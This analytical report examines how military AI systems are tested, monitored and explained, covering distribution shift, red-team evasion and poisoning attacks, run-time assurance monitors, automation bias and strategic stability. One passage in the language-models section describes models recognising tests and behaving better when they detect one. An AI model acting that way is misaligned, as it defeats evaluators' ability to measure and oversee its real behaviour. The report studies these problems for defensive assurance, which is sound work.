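Testers can use a computer to fly a simulated munition thousands of times overnight and stage events too rare or dangerous for a test range. The traditional method is to test performance under evenly spaced conditions and assume that it changes smoothly in between. This works for aircraft because engineers know from physics where to expect abrupt changes, such as near the speed of sound. No comparable theory predicts where a learned model will fail, and a tiny change in the input can alter its output completely. The Department of Defense warns that the traditional method therefore tends to make such systems look more predictable than they are.

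Its guidebook recommends testing average and worst-case performance separately. Testing under evenly spaced conditions is still adequate for measuring the average. For the worst case, testers search for conditions that make the model fail. They might begin with an image of a bus that the model recognises easily, then lengthen the shadow beside it and find that the model's confidence drops. They would then lengthen the shadow further and add dust, keeping each change that lowers the model's confidence, until it labels the bus a tank. For some trained models, mathematicians can also calculate a guaranteed limit on the error, which trials can't provide, however many are run.

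Another technique, combinatorial testing, reduces the number of tests needed when there are many conditions. The ten scene features have almost ten million combinations but only 1,125 pairs of values, and a few dozen well-chosen scenes can include every pair. Testing those scenes will find a failure that occurs whenever dust and low sun coincide, but it may miss one that also requires a wet road.

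Simulated scenes can make a system look better or worse than it is. The Ministry of Defence notes that a model may rely on different features from those a human would use, so an image that looks perfect to an engineer may contain an artificial texture that the model depends on. Testers can check for this with little effort by running the same few dozen cases in the simulator and on the range. If the results differ, the thousands of overnight simulated flights are much weaker evidence of how the system will behave.

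Governments have not agreed on how much simulation to require. When the CCW expert group debated a draft text on autonomous weapons in September 2026, Australia, Mexico and Ukraine favoured requiring realistic simulations, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Britain wanted simulations only "when necessary", because other evidence might be enough. A speaker from Utrecht University thought the wording on test environments mattered more, and proposed that they be both representative and anticipated. This wording matters because a state could otherwise test a weapon in a realistic simulation of a desert and then use it in a city.

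Testers have to keep some of their test cases secret, whatever the mix of real and simulated ones. The Department of Defense manual requires an independent test set that shares no cases with the training data, contains some unfamiliar conditions, and is never given to the developers. Otherwise developers would adjust the model to the test, often without meaning to. Even a secret set becomes less useful if testers report detailed results after every attempt, because each report reveals a little of its contents. The manual therefore provides for adding cases to the set over time.

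### Field trials and distribution shift

Field trials can reveal problems that a simulator leaves out. Suppliers often compress a model to fit a drone's small onboard computer, and the compressed version can behave differently from the laboratory version. People also behave differently in the field. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's innovation unit asked suppliers in March 2026 for a test system that compares humans alone, AI alone and the two together, including when networks are failing. An AI aid's own score matters little if an analyst does no better with it than without it.

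Large exercises are more realistic, but Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, warns that their results may overstate readiness for battle when they lack the stress and unpredictability of a real opponent. Pentagon officials also want to judge systems by how they perform in combat. In an October 2026 letter on autonomous systems, they wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which ones to buy in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat is realistic, but errors are hard to count there because often nobody can visit the site of a strike to see what the drone hit, and an error may kill civilians before anyone finds it.

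A mismatch between test and battlefield can be large even if the test itself is honest. Suppose a drone fails on 0.1 per cent of missions over open ground and 3 per cent over towns. Town cases make up 5 per cent of the test set, so the measured failure rate is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 3% = 0.245%.

The army then fights a campaign in which 60 per cent of missions are over towns:

0.40 × 0.1% + 0.60 × 3% = 1.84%.

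The drone hasn't changed, but it now fails about seven and a half times as often. With a failure rate of 0.245 per cent in testing, it would have had about a 48 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. In nearly half of such programmes, testers would therefore certify 99 per cent reliability for a drone that falls short of it in the campaign.

Testers can solve this by reporting results for each type of terrain separately, so that commanders can weight them by the terrain they expect. This only works if there are enough trials in towns. In a test of 2,000 cases with 5 per cent in towns, testers would see about three failures in 100 town cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.5 per cent. If they put half of the 2,000 cases in towns, about 30 failures in 1,000 would narrow the range to roughly 2 to 4 per cent. A good test set therefore contains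 a much larger share of difficult cases than soldiers are likely to meet. Testers can correct for this afterwards, but they cannot correct for types of terrain that the test left out.

### Testing against a deceptive enemy

The Department of Defense manual requires systems to be tested against several kinds of attack. In evasion, an enemy disguises something so that the system misreads it, for example by painting a pattern on a lorry. In poisoning, the enemy corrupts the data the system learns from. An enemy may also query a system repeatedly or try to extract information from it. In testing, a "red team" playing the enemy normally carries out these attacks.

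The zero-failure formula does not apply to a red team's results. If the team tries 299 decoys and none works, that does not show that 99 per cent of enemy decoys will fail, because an enemy does not choose decoys at random and needs only one that works. It is more useful to report how much effort the team needed to succeed. For example, testers might report that two engineers with a captured drone found a reliable decoy after a month of work, while a team without a drone found none. The buyer can then ask how many drones the enemy is likely to capture.

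The red team should also try simple methods that require no knowledge of machine learning, such as jamming a satellite signal or covering a tank with a tarpaulin. It should keep testing after its first success, since fixing one weakness sometimes creates another.

### Monitoring and retesting

The Department of Defense manual directs test organisations to enable timely detection of "data drift", or distribution shift after fielding. It also calls for a monitoring plan with events that trigger new tests. Monitoring a system's inputs often reveals drift sooner than monitoring its failures. In the campaign above, about 12 of 20 missions would be over towns, while the test mix would lead the system's owner to expect one. That difference would be obvious in the first day or two. The expected number of failures over the same 20 missions is less than one, and a failure might go unnoticed.

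The US auditors surveyed officials from 10 military AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may excuse some of these gaps, but monitoring is much easier to build in from the start than to add later.

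Updates cause the biggest difficulty. An engineer who changes one line of conventional software can often work out which functions it affects. Retraining a learned model changes many of its internal numbers at once, so the model may get better at recognising camouflaged tanks but worse at recognising ambulances. Strictly, testers have to restart the count of failure-free trials from zero with every new version.

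A force that runs 20 field trials a day and updates its software every month can test each version about 600 times. If all 600 trials succeed, they support a claim of 99.5 per cent reliability. Kreps describes how developers of Ukraine's Delta battle-management system have delivered wartime updates within days. Three days allow 60 trials, which support a claim of 95 per cent if all succeed. Forces that update this often may be right to do so, since an old version that the enemy has learned to fool is no safer, but they can't claim 99.9 per cent reliability from field trials.

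Forces can recover some of the loss. Automated regression testing, which reruns old cases to see whether anything has got worse, takes only hours. Those cases should include every failure that soldiers have reported. A force can also give a new version to a few units first and keep the old one in case it needs to switch back. Substantial changes may also need a new legal review. The US directive on autonomy in weapons requires developers to demonstrate, before a weapon is fielded, that they can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves.

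### Language models and agents

Language models complicate each of these steps. They calculate probabilities for the next word and usually select one partly at random, so the same prompt can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Testing each prompt once is therefore not enough. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model answers a given prompt acceptably at least 95 per cent of the time, testers need 59 acceptable answers out of 59. A computer can easily generate the 59,000 answers needed for a thousand prompts, but someone has to mark them. Removing the random selection helps, though the answer may still change if an officer words the question differently.

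The range of possible inputs is also much larger. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 words, and even the tiny fraction that make sense are far too many to test. Users will also find new purposes for the model. The Department of Defense acknowledges that testers may have to find out which other tasks a generative model is reliable for, and calls such testing a discipline "still in its infancy". Performance varies a great deal between tasks. According to War on the Rocks, leading models invented facts in roughly 27 to 85 per cent of their replies to short factual questions on one benchmark. Newer models may do better, but a good score on summarising reports is still weak evidence that a model knows about enemy radar.

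Errors can accumulate when a model works as an agent, carrying out a series of actions with software tools. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 50-step task without error only about 61 per cent of the time. Some errors are harmless and the agent corrects some itself, but others, such as reading a grid reference from the wrong column, affect everything that follows. So testers have to run whole tasks as well as single steps.

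Most of these models come from commercial suppliers, who update them every few months. The Pentagon aims to field new models within 30 days of release, which leaves little time for independent tests, and War on the Rocks reports that the department relies heavily on the suppliers' own benchmarks. A contract can at least require the supplier to keep a tested version available and give notice before replacing it.

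Some models can also recognise a test. Invented country names, tidy maps and a predictable enemy can all reveal that a task is a military exercise. If a model behaves better when it detects such clues, the tests will not accurately measure how it behaves in real use. For example, a model might break its instructions in 1 per cent of real tasks but never in a task it identifies as a test. If it recognised 90 per cent of tests, it would break its instructions about once in 1,000 tests, a tenth of the real rate.

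Progress between versions is then hard to interpret. If a newer model breaks its instructions less often in tests but also recognises more of the tests as tests, testers cannot tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real operations. They can reduce the problem by building tests from the records of real missions, including the details a model could use to tell a mission from a test, and by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its logged behaviour in service. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the tests.

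### Whether testing can ever suffice

The Department of Defense accepts that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible for many AI components". Because an enemy chooses the conditions and the software changes every month, sceptics could conclude that no test programme can show a learned weapon to be predictable enough. The Ministry of Defence is more optimistic. It accepts that some concepts may be impossible to deliver safely and ethically, but thinks it much more likely that careful development could make any given concept acceptable.

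Nobody tests conventional weapons or soldiers exhaustively either, as defenders of testing can reasonably point out. An army sends a recruit to war after a few months of training, with no proof that he will identify targets correctly 99.99 per cent of the time. But recruits differ from one another, so a whole battalion is unlikely to repeat one recruit's mistake in the same minute. A thousand drones with identical software can all make the same mistake at once, so using them requires either stronger evidence or tighter limits.

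Run-time limits, which restrict a system while it operates, can provide part of the assurance needed. In a design called run-time assurance, a monitor checks the learned model and switches control to a simpler, more dependable program when it detects a problem, such as an input unlike anything in the training data. Suppose the model fails in 1 per cent of cases. The monitor catches 95 per cent of these failures, but it also interrupts 2 per cent of the cases the model would have handled correctly, and the simpler program fails in 5 per cent of the cases it receives. The total failure rate is then about 0.2 per cent, a fifth of the original.

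Testers still have to test the simpler program, the monitor and the handover between them, because about three-quarters of the remaining failures in the example come from the simpler program. The monitor can also fail just when the model does. If both use the same camera, a decoy that fools one may fool the other.

Fixed limits are easier to verify. Engineers can use conventional software, which they know how to test, to make a munition shut down after ten minutes or to allow it only one attack before a person checks the result. With the one-attack rule in place, testers only have to prove that the rule works and that the risk from one attack is acceptable, not that the munition will never attack 20 vehicles in a row. Such limits seem the best answer to the sceptics, at least for weapons that fly short missions in places a commander knows. They help less with a munition that must search a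 city for hours, because limits tight enough to make it safe would also make it useless.

A shutdown timer would not help with decision-support systems, where the usual safeguard is the person reading the output. That person needs testing too, for fatigue and for bias towards the machine. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) cites an argument by the philosopher John Zerilli and his co-authors that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop checking a system that is nearly always right. Testers can measure this by planting errors among the recommendations during an exercise and counting how many the staff catch.

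Pfaff's own objection is that reliability testing only suits outputs that can be checked. He accepts it for systems that classify vehicles, because someone can in principle go and see what the vehicle is. But nobody can know in advance whether a plan or a prediction of enemy intent is right, and even afterwards, a plan's failure doesn't prove it was the wrong choice, since it may have been the best one available. He would instead judge whether the whole team of people and machines keeps adapting well to its surroundings. This is sensible advice for a headquarters, but it is hard to turn into a test with a pass mark.

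He probably gives up on testing too early, though. Testers can check a plan for impossible fuel loads or routes through a hospital. They can also check whether events to which a system assigns a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. This requires many similar events. Enemy supply convoys are common enough, but no country has ever launched a nuclear missile at another, so testers of a system that predicts nuclear attack can count only its false alarms.

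## Making a system transparent to its users, reviewers and investigators

Testers may find that a munition mistakes buses for tanks at dusk, but this finding prevents an accident only if the person approving an attack gets it in a form they can use in the time available. A commander planning next week's operations, a lawyer deciding whether the weapon is lawful, and an investigator examining a strike on a bus need the same finding in different forms.

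### What governments mean by the word

Governments use "transparency" for several of these duties. Marijan finds that for some it means disclosing how they test and evaluate their systems, while for others it means only that their own commanders understand the systems and can intervene. The United States has used the word both ways. Under Measure F of its Political Declaration, methods, data sources and documentation should be "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". At a CCW meeting in March 2024, its diplomats praised the convention as a forum for promoting transparency, apparently in the arms-control sense of openness between states. This section considers only audiences working within one state; disclosure to rivals raises separate problems.

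The US National Academies distinguish display transparency, which lets people understand what a system is doing in real time, from explainability, which helps them understand what it has already done. In the UNIDIR study *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Puscas (2022) considers display transparency arguably more valuable during operations, and explanations more useful when there is time for a review.

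| Audience | Question | What to supply | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Should I distrust this output? | A warning about untested conditions or faults, and evidence that takes seconds to check | With each recommendation |
| Commander | Where can I rely on this system? | Two pages of approved conditions, error rates for each, and known failures | Before planning, and after every update |
| Legal reviewer | Can our forces use it lawfully as intended? | The full test report, including failures and untested conditions | Before fielding, and after significant changes |
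| Investigator | What happened, and why? | A protected log and an archived copy of the software | Recorded during use, available within days |

An operator gets more from a warning such as "dusk: accuracy not tested" than from an account of how the network works. Puscas cites studies in which information about a system's uncertainty improved performance, including when people had to take over from it. But warnings have to be rare. If 2 of 40 recommended targets carry one, a staff officer with ten minutes can spend ten seconds on each of the other 38 and almost two minutes on each of those 2. If 30 carry one, the warnings hardly help. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that testers should assess whether a system reliably warns its operator when it is not working as designed because of a manufacturing fault,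 hacking or corrupted software.

Boothby also holds that commanders may assume the weapons their state issues are lawful, within any limits in the legal review or the instructions for use. If the reviewer knows about the dusk problem but the instructions omit it, it is hard to blame the commander for flying at dusk. The limits therefore belong in the document commanders read, and someone has to reissue it whenever an update changes the error rates.

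Boothby asks whether good test results are enough for a legal reviewer if nobody knows how the system produced them, since it may reach the right answers for the wrong reasons. A vehicle detector that relies on muddy roads to identify tanks could pass every test in a muddy country. Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set higher thresholds for more dangerous uses. A reviewer can ask testers for trials that separate the target from its usual surroundings, for example by showing the system tanks on clean tarmac and buses in mud.

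Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, report that companies often keep their methods secret for fear of losing a competitive advantage. They suggest contracts that keep a system closed to the market but let trusted government partners audit it. A ministry has to negotiate these terms before it buys, because it has much less leverage afterwards. Marijan adds that suppliers can game their own certifications, so the ministry also needs staff who can assess those certifications.

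### A minimum record of one engagement

Because learned software has no faulty rule for investigators to find, they depend heavily on what the force recorded at the time. This is a minimum record for an invented case, in which a targeting aid recommends a strike on a vehicle:

| Item | Example | What it lets an investigator establish |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | Recognition model 4.2, with the settings used that day | Whether testers had approved this version |
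| Sensor inputs | Six seconds of infrared video, with time, position and sensor faults | What information was available |
| Scores | Tank 0.81, lorry 0.15, bus 0.04; threshold 0.80 | How close the system came to making no recommendation |
| Alternatives shown | Two other vehicles; no option to wait for a second drone | What choices the operator had |
| Time the human had | 11 seconds available, 4 used | Whether checking was feasible |
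| Human action | Named officer approved without enlarging the image | Who decided, and after what check |

An investigator who saw only the scores might suspect a machine error. The last three rows suggest that the unit had also got into the habit of approving quickly, and that the screen's designers had left out the most cautious option. The investigator would want to know all of this before blaming the officer.

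With the first two items, engineers can run the same model on the same video, then alter the video to find out what mattered. If the tank score falls sharply when they remove a patch of heat from the engine, that heat probably contributed to the score. A force with a good record can therefore work out an explanation months later, but no explanation method can replace a missing record. This is a good reason to put traceability first, as did the Israeli colonel whom Marijan quotes. Traceability also requires archiving every version, which is a chore for forces that update their software every few days. For language models, the record must include the full prompt and any random settings, or the replay may give a different answer.

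A munition usually destroys its memory when it explodes, so it has to transmit the record first. Six seconds of video at 4 megabits per second comes to 3 megabytes, which would take four minutes to send over a jammed link carrying 100 kilobits per second. A 50-kilobyte still image would take about four seconds. If the munition has no link at all, the force can at least record the munition's settings and what the commander knew at launch.

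Forces should also keep records of recommendations that operators rejected. Without them, nobody can calculate how often operators disagree with the system, or notice that a unit has approved 400 recommendations in a row. Someone outside the unit should hold a copy, because the unit's members may have reasons to edit the records.

### Explanation methods and their limits

A simpler model fitted to a network's outputs only approximates the network. Suppose the two agree on 950 of 1,000 vehicles, and the network misidentifies 20. All 20 mistakes could be among the 50 disagreements. The simpler model would then reproduce none of the network's mistakes, which are the cases an investigator most needs explained.

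Feature attribution estimates how much each part of an input contributed to an output. A popular method called LIME makes many small changes to an input, records how the output changes, and fits a formula to the results:

score ≈ b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

For an image, each x is 1 if a part is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and each b estimates that part's contribution. If hiding the turret lowers the model's score for "tank" by 0.3 but hiding the road lowers it by 0.5, the model relies more on the road, and its engineers have found a serious flaw. However, the formula describes the model's behaviour only for images similar to that one, and Puscas notes that LIME is sometimes unreliable.

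An attribution can also look convincing while explaining very little. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) describes an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which two heatmaps mark the parts of a dog photograph that were relevant to a system's classification. One shows the evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky and the other shows the evidence that it is a transverse flute, yet the two maps look almost the same. A person who saw only the husky map would probably find it reassuring because it highlights the dog, but it does not show how the system used those pixels.

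Some systems explain an output by showing the training images they treat as most similar to the input. If a system labels a blurred shape a missile launcher and three of the five images shown are of fuel lorries, the operator has reason to doubt the label. But two images can look alike to a person because of features the system did not use.

Confidence scores are compact, but they are easy to misread. Puscas asks what an operator should do with an 87 per cent probability that a target is legitimate, and whether the screen should instead say that it is 13 per cent uncertain. The number also depends on the test conditions. If half the vehicles in the test were tanks, a score of 87 per cent corresponds to odds of 87 to 13, or about 6.7 to 1. On a road where only 1 vehicle in 20 is a tank, the odds before looking are 1 to 19, so the odds after looking are

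6.7 × 1/19 ≈ 0.35,

which is a probability of about 26 per cent. The software and its score are the same, but three out of four such vehicles are now something else. A commander's two pages should therefore state the mix of vehicles behind any score.

A language model can write out reasons for its answer. This is the easiest kind of explanation to read, but the reasons are also generated text, and nothing guarantees that they describe the calculation that produced the answer. A model might recommend a route because similar wording in its training data usually preceded that route, then cite fuel and terrain. Testers can check for this by changing a detail, such as the order in which the prompt lists the routes. If the recommendation changes with the order while the stated reasons still concern fuel, those reasons are not the real cause. An officer can still check whether the fuel figures are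 right, so good reasons have some value as arguments for the plan, even though they are not a record of how the model chose it.

### Whether soldiers need explanations

Wood argues that explainability matters less to soldiers than the official lists suggest. Many autonomous weapons use no AI, or only forms so simple that there is little to explain. When an opaque weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations. A pre-launch list of everything it might react to would be either incomplete or too long to use. When someone does supervise the weapon, a short explanation may omit the factor that matters, and the operator may not have time to read a full one.

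Wood thinks soldiers should instead be handlers who train with a particular system, as dog handlers do. He can distinguish six ways his own dog, Buddy, sniffs, including a faster, more frantic sniff that means Buddy knows there is food nearby. A stranger with a written guide would have to ask, "Faster and more frantic than what?" Wood fears that explanations will lead armed forces to believe that anyone can operate any system, and that explainability will become a formality before deployment. He does think explanations are valuable to designers and to engineers investigating faults.

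The analogy is helpful for a system that stays the same, but new software may change how a drone behaves every month, in a way that Buddy does not change. Handlers also learn only from situations they have experienced, so distribution shift can mislead them too. Wood's argument is stronger against filling an operator's screen with heatmaps than against telling a handler what an update has changed.

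Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* argues for a legal duty of explicability for weapons. Its reason is that opaque systems make it hard to predict outcomes and hold people accountable, which is especially serious when the outcome is death or injury. Civilian law already addresses this problem by regulating systems and by requiring explanations for people harmed by automated processing. A similar duty for weapons would prohibit some designs. It would also give legal reviewers a standard to apply and make it easier to judge how forces used the weapons that remained legal.

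Minor and colleagues compare this with European data-protection law, which they say gives a person subject to an automated decision the right to a meaningful explanation from a human being. Their colleague Richard Moyes adds that an organisation can always name an officer to take the blame, but an officer who has not understood the system is not morally responsible in any real sense. The legal scholars Kwik and van Engers, as summarised in the Asser Institute's *Performance or explainability*, also find it difficult to hold people legally accountable for outcomes they could not reasonably have foreseen. People could therefore cite a system's opacity in their defence.

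The civilian parallel is imperfect because someone refused a loan can ask for the reasons and appeal, whereas the person a munition hits may be dead, and an army will not explain its targeting to an enemy during a war. The duty of explicability would have to be owed mainly to commanders beforehand and to investigators afterwards, with some account given to victims' families once the information no longer had to be secret. Puscas also warns that a fully explainable system could leave the operator with all the blame for an error. The duty would therefore need to cover designers and reviewers as well.

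Wood could accept much of such a duty, since he also wants users to know when a system will fail. But Article 36 would prohibit a learned system whose triggers nobody can describe, while Wood would let a force use it if its handlers could predict its behavior from experience.

### Experiments on automation bias

An operator who knows a system's limits may still defer to it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied this in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones and practised on five. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more, which were partly hidden. After most answers they received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and were told that this adviser was either extensively tested or still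 in testing. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right, and participants could then change their answers.

Participants who knew least about AI switched about 20 per cent of the time after receiving its advice. The rate was 25 per cent for those with moderate knowledge and 16 per cent for those with the most, which suggests that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But a switch can be a sensible correction, so these figures measure the influence of the advice and not only errors. The most knowledgeable group was probably small, since only 25 participants answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly.

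Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. These seem to be percentages of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the adjusted estimates are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

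The cadets also paid more attention to testing. They switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made little difference to the young public sample. This suggests that trained people use such information, which is encouraging for anyone writing a commander's two pages.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make distrust far more common than overtrust. That figure is doubtful because the researchers counted participants as rejecting advice if they did not switch to it. The number of cadet trials, 516, is close to the expected number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524), so those counted as rejecting advice probably include many cadets who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

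It is also unclear how much of the cadets' advantage comes from training. During practice, the public sample got 52 per cent right, little better than guessing, while the cadets got 77 per cent. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the two surveys were three years apart, and the cadets were volunteers earning a little course credit. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

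Both experiments may understate the problem, because participants had to commit to an answer before receiving advice, whereas an officer reviewing a list of recommended targets sees the machine's answer first. The experiments also could not measure errors of omission, in which people miss a threat because the system raised no alert.

Experts disagree about which kind of error explains the best-known military case. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Wood cites an analysis that blames a poor interface and overconfidence in the ship's Aegis combat system. Kahn and colleagues say Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian but the crew rejected its output. Training people simply to trust machines less would help prevent the first kind of error but make the second more likely.

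### Whether explanations correct overtrust

Recent experiments, mostly on civilian tasks, give little support to the theory that people will reject bad AI advice if they see the bad reasons behind it. Designers often rely on this theory when they propose explanations as the remedy for automation bias. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct AI advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. People overrode wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time with explanations and 40.0 per cent without them, a difference that could easily be chance. If the AI were right in 80 per cent of cases, the share of good decisions would rise from about 64 to 67 per cent, because people would accept more of the good advice.

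*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested 48 people on parole decisions. They agreed with the AI 58.9 per cent of the time without explanations and 56.6 per cent with them, which was not a significant difference. The study counted agreement whether or not the AI was right, so it could have missed an improvement in judgement.

Explanations can also make overtrust worse. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, cites a study in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. When the model was wrong, they did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. It also cites a neuroradiology study in which GPT-4's detailed, fluent explanations led people to defer to its recommendations, even wrong ones. Users could therefore praise a military interface in a survey even if it misleads them more than the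 alternatives would.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make an answer much easier to check than to work out alone. An operator can see in a second or two whether an enlarged picture of a supposed gun barrel actually shows a drainpipe, but cannot check a list of forty weighted factors so easily. Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer also helps, according to the same research. This takes time, but a headquarters could require it for a random tenth of recommendations, which would keep its staff in practice and show how often they disagree with the system.

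The layout of the screen also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions. They were less likely to correct errors when a correction took extra effort. If an officer can approve a target with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the software encourages approval. Rejecting a target should be at least as easy as approving it, and the officer can add the reasons later.

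### Whether intelligibility costs performance

Puscas states the usual view that readable models, such as those that add up weighted factors, are far less powerful than black boxes. This is largely true for images and language. No short list of rules can describe how a tank looks from every angle, for example. It is less true when the inputs are a few meaningful measurements. Wood notes that close-in weapons that defend ships against missiles rely mainly on an object's speed and heading, and an engineer can write readable rules for those. A procurement officer should therefore ask suppliers of a black box to build a readable model for the same task and test whether the black box performs better.

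Even where a readable model is less accurate, people working with it may catch more of its mistakes. Suppose an opaque model errs in 3 per cent of cases and its operators catch a tenth of those errors, leaving 2.7 per cent. Suppose a readable model errs in 6 per cent of cases. If its operators catch half of those errors, 3 per cent remain and the opaque model is still better, but if they catch 60 per cent, 2.4 per cent remain and the readable model is better. The experiments on explanations suggest that catch rates this high are unlikely unless checking is quick, so the buyer should measure them with real operators at a realistic pace.

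Designers can also divide the task. A learned model can find vehicles in a video, while written rules determine what the system does next. The rules might stop it from recommending anything within 300 metres of a hospital or when the camera reports a fault. The model keeps its accuracy, and commanders, lawyers and investigators can read the rules. However, the model's mistakes remain hard to explain, and if it labels a bus on an empty road as a tank, the rules cannot prevent an attack on the bus.

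## Judging whether a system makes war more likely

A munition can pass its tests, come with accurate instructions and keep a complete log, and still make war more likely. To judge whether it does, an assessor must first define stability.

### What counts as stability

Scholars disagree about what strategic stability means. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) gives a narrow definition, in which no country has an incentive to attempt a disarming nuclear first strike, and a broad one, in which nuclear-armed states do not fight each other at all. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) uses one in between, in which no rival feels pressed into a war it does not want. An invasion to gain territory is not a failure of stability under this third definition.

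The verdict on a system can depend on the definition of stability. If a state bought a drone swarm that could overrun a border province but could not damage its rival's nuclear missiles, stability would worsen under the broad definition but be unaffected under the narrow one. A system can also improve stability under the narrow definition while worsening it under the broad one. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, mention the political scientist Glenn Snyder's "stability-instability paradox", in which a state with a more secure nuclear deterrent takes more risks in smaller conflicts. An assessor should therefore write down the definition before judging the system.

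Crisis stability and arms-race stability are less disputed. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) takes its definitions of both from a 1985 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress. Crisis stability is the degree to which the characteristics of the forces reduce the incentive to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. A weapon harms it by adding a reason to attack quickly, before leaders can gather information and weigh their options. A deployment harms arms-race stability if the other side is likely to respond with its own, which then provokes another.

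An arms race can make striking first more attractive in a crisis. In a hypothetical case, two rivals each have 100 missiles in silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. If each missile carries one warhead, firing all 100 missiles destroys at most 50 silos. If each carries ten, 20 missiles are enough to destroy all 100 silos. Fear of a crisis can also drive an arms race, and Altmann and Sauer give the development of nuclear submarines as an example.

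### The fear of being struck first

Schelling described a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

A game with invented numbers shows how this works between states. Red and Blue can each wait or strike, and the payoffs to Red are:

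| | Blue waits | Blue strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Red waits | 0 | −100 |
| Red strikes | −40 | −70 |

Blue's payoffs are the mirror image. Red never gains from war, but being struck while waiting is the worst outcome. If p is the chance that Blue strikes, Red can expect −100p from waiting. From striking, it can expect

−40(1 − p) − 70p = −40 − 30p.

Striking is the better choice when −40 − 30p is greater than −100p, which means when p exceeds 40/70, or about 57 per cent.

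Now suppose both sides buy faster autonomous systems. A side that strikes alone loses 20 instead of 40, because it destroys more before the victim can respond. If both strike, each loses 60 instead of 70. Red's expected payoff from striking becomes −20 − 40p, and the threshold falls to 20/60, or about 33 per cent. A government that has no idea what its rival will do, and so puts the chance of a strike at 50 per cent, would have waited before but would strike now.

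Altmann and Sauer argue that three advantages of uncrewed weapons together create a strong incentive to attack first. The weapons keep the attacker's soldiers out of danger, they can be cheap, and a swarm attacking from many directions is hard to stop. They do not think any one of these advantages would transform decisions alone.

The fear is reciprocal because Blue may strike simply out of fear of Red. Suppose Red thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that Blue has already decided on war, which is below both thresholds. With the old weapons, Red would strike only if it also saw a more than 43 per cent chance that Blue, if it had not decided on war, would strike out of fear. With the new weapons, Red would strike if it put that chance above 11 per cent. Blue is making the same calculation about Red, so anything that makes one side more afraid also gives the other more reason to fear an attack.

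The game also shows that protecting Red's forces would help. If Red would lose 80 instead of 100 when struck while waiting, its original threshold would rise from 57 to 80 per cent. AI that helps to hide or repair those forces could reduce Red's loss. Real governments do not know their payoffs, and frightened leaders may not calculate at all. The game is therefore more useful for judging whether a new system raises or lowers the threshold than for estimating the chance of war.

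### How AI could push states towards war

Pressure to strike first leads to deliberate escalation, but escalation can also be inadvertent or accidental. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, distinguish these two kinds in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025). Escalation is inadvertent when a state crosses a rival's threshold without expecting to, and accidental when it results from a mistake or an unauthorised act. The mechanisms below can produce all three kinds.

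Faster weapons leave less time to decide. Both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War, and Altmann and Sauer note that people had time to check them because bombers took hours to arrive and ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes. Horowitz worries most about the pace of conventional war, because a government that expects to lose one before it can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons may adopt "launch on warning", which means firing before the enemy's warheads land. How much this matters depends on how ready a country already keeps its nuclear weapons. According to SIPRI, Russia and the United States can launch within minutes, while China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which gives them longer to discover a mistake.

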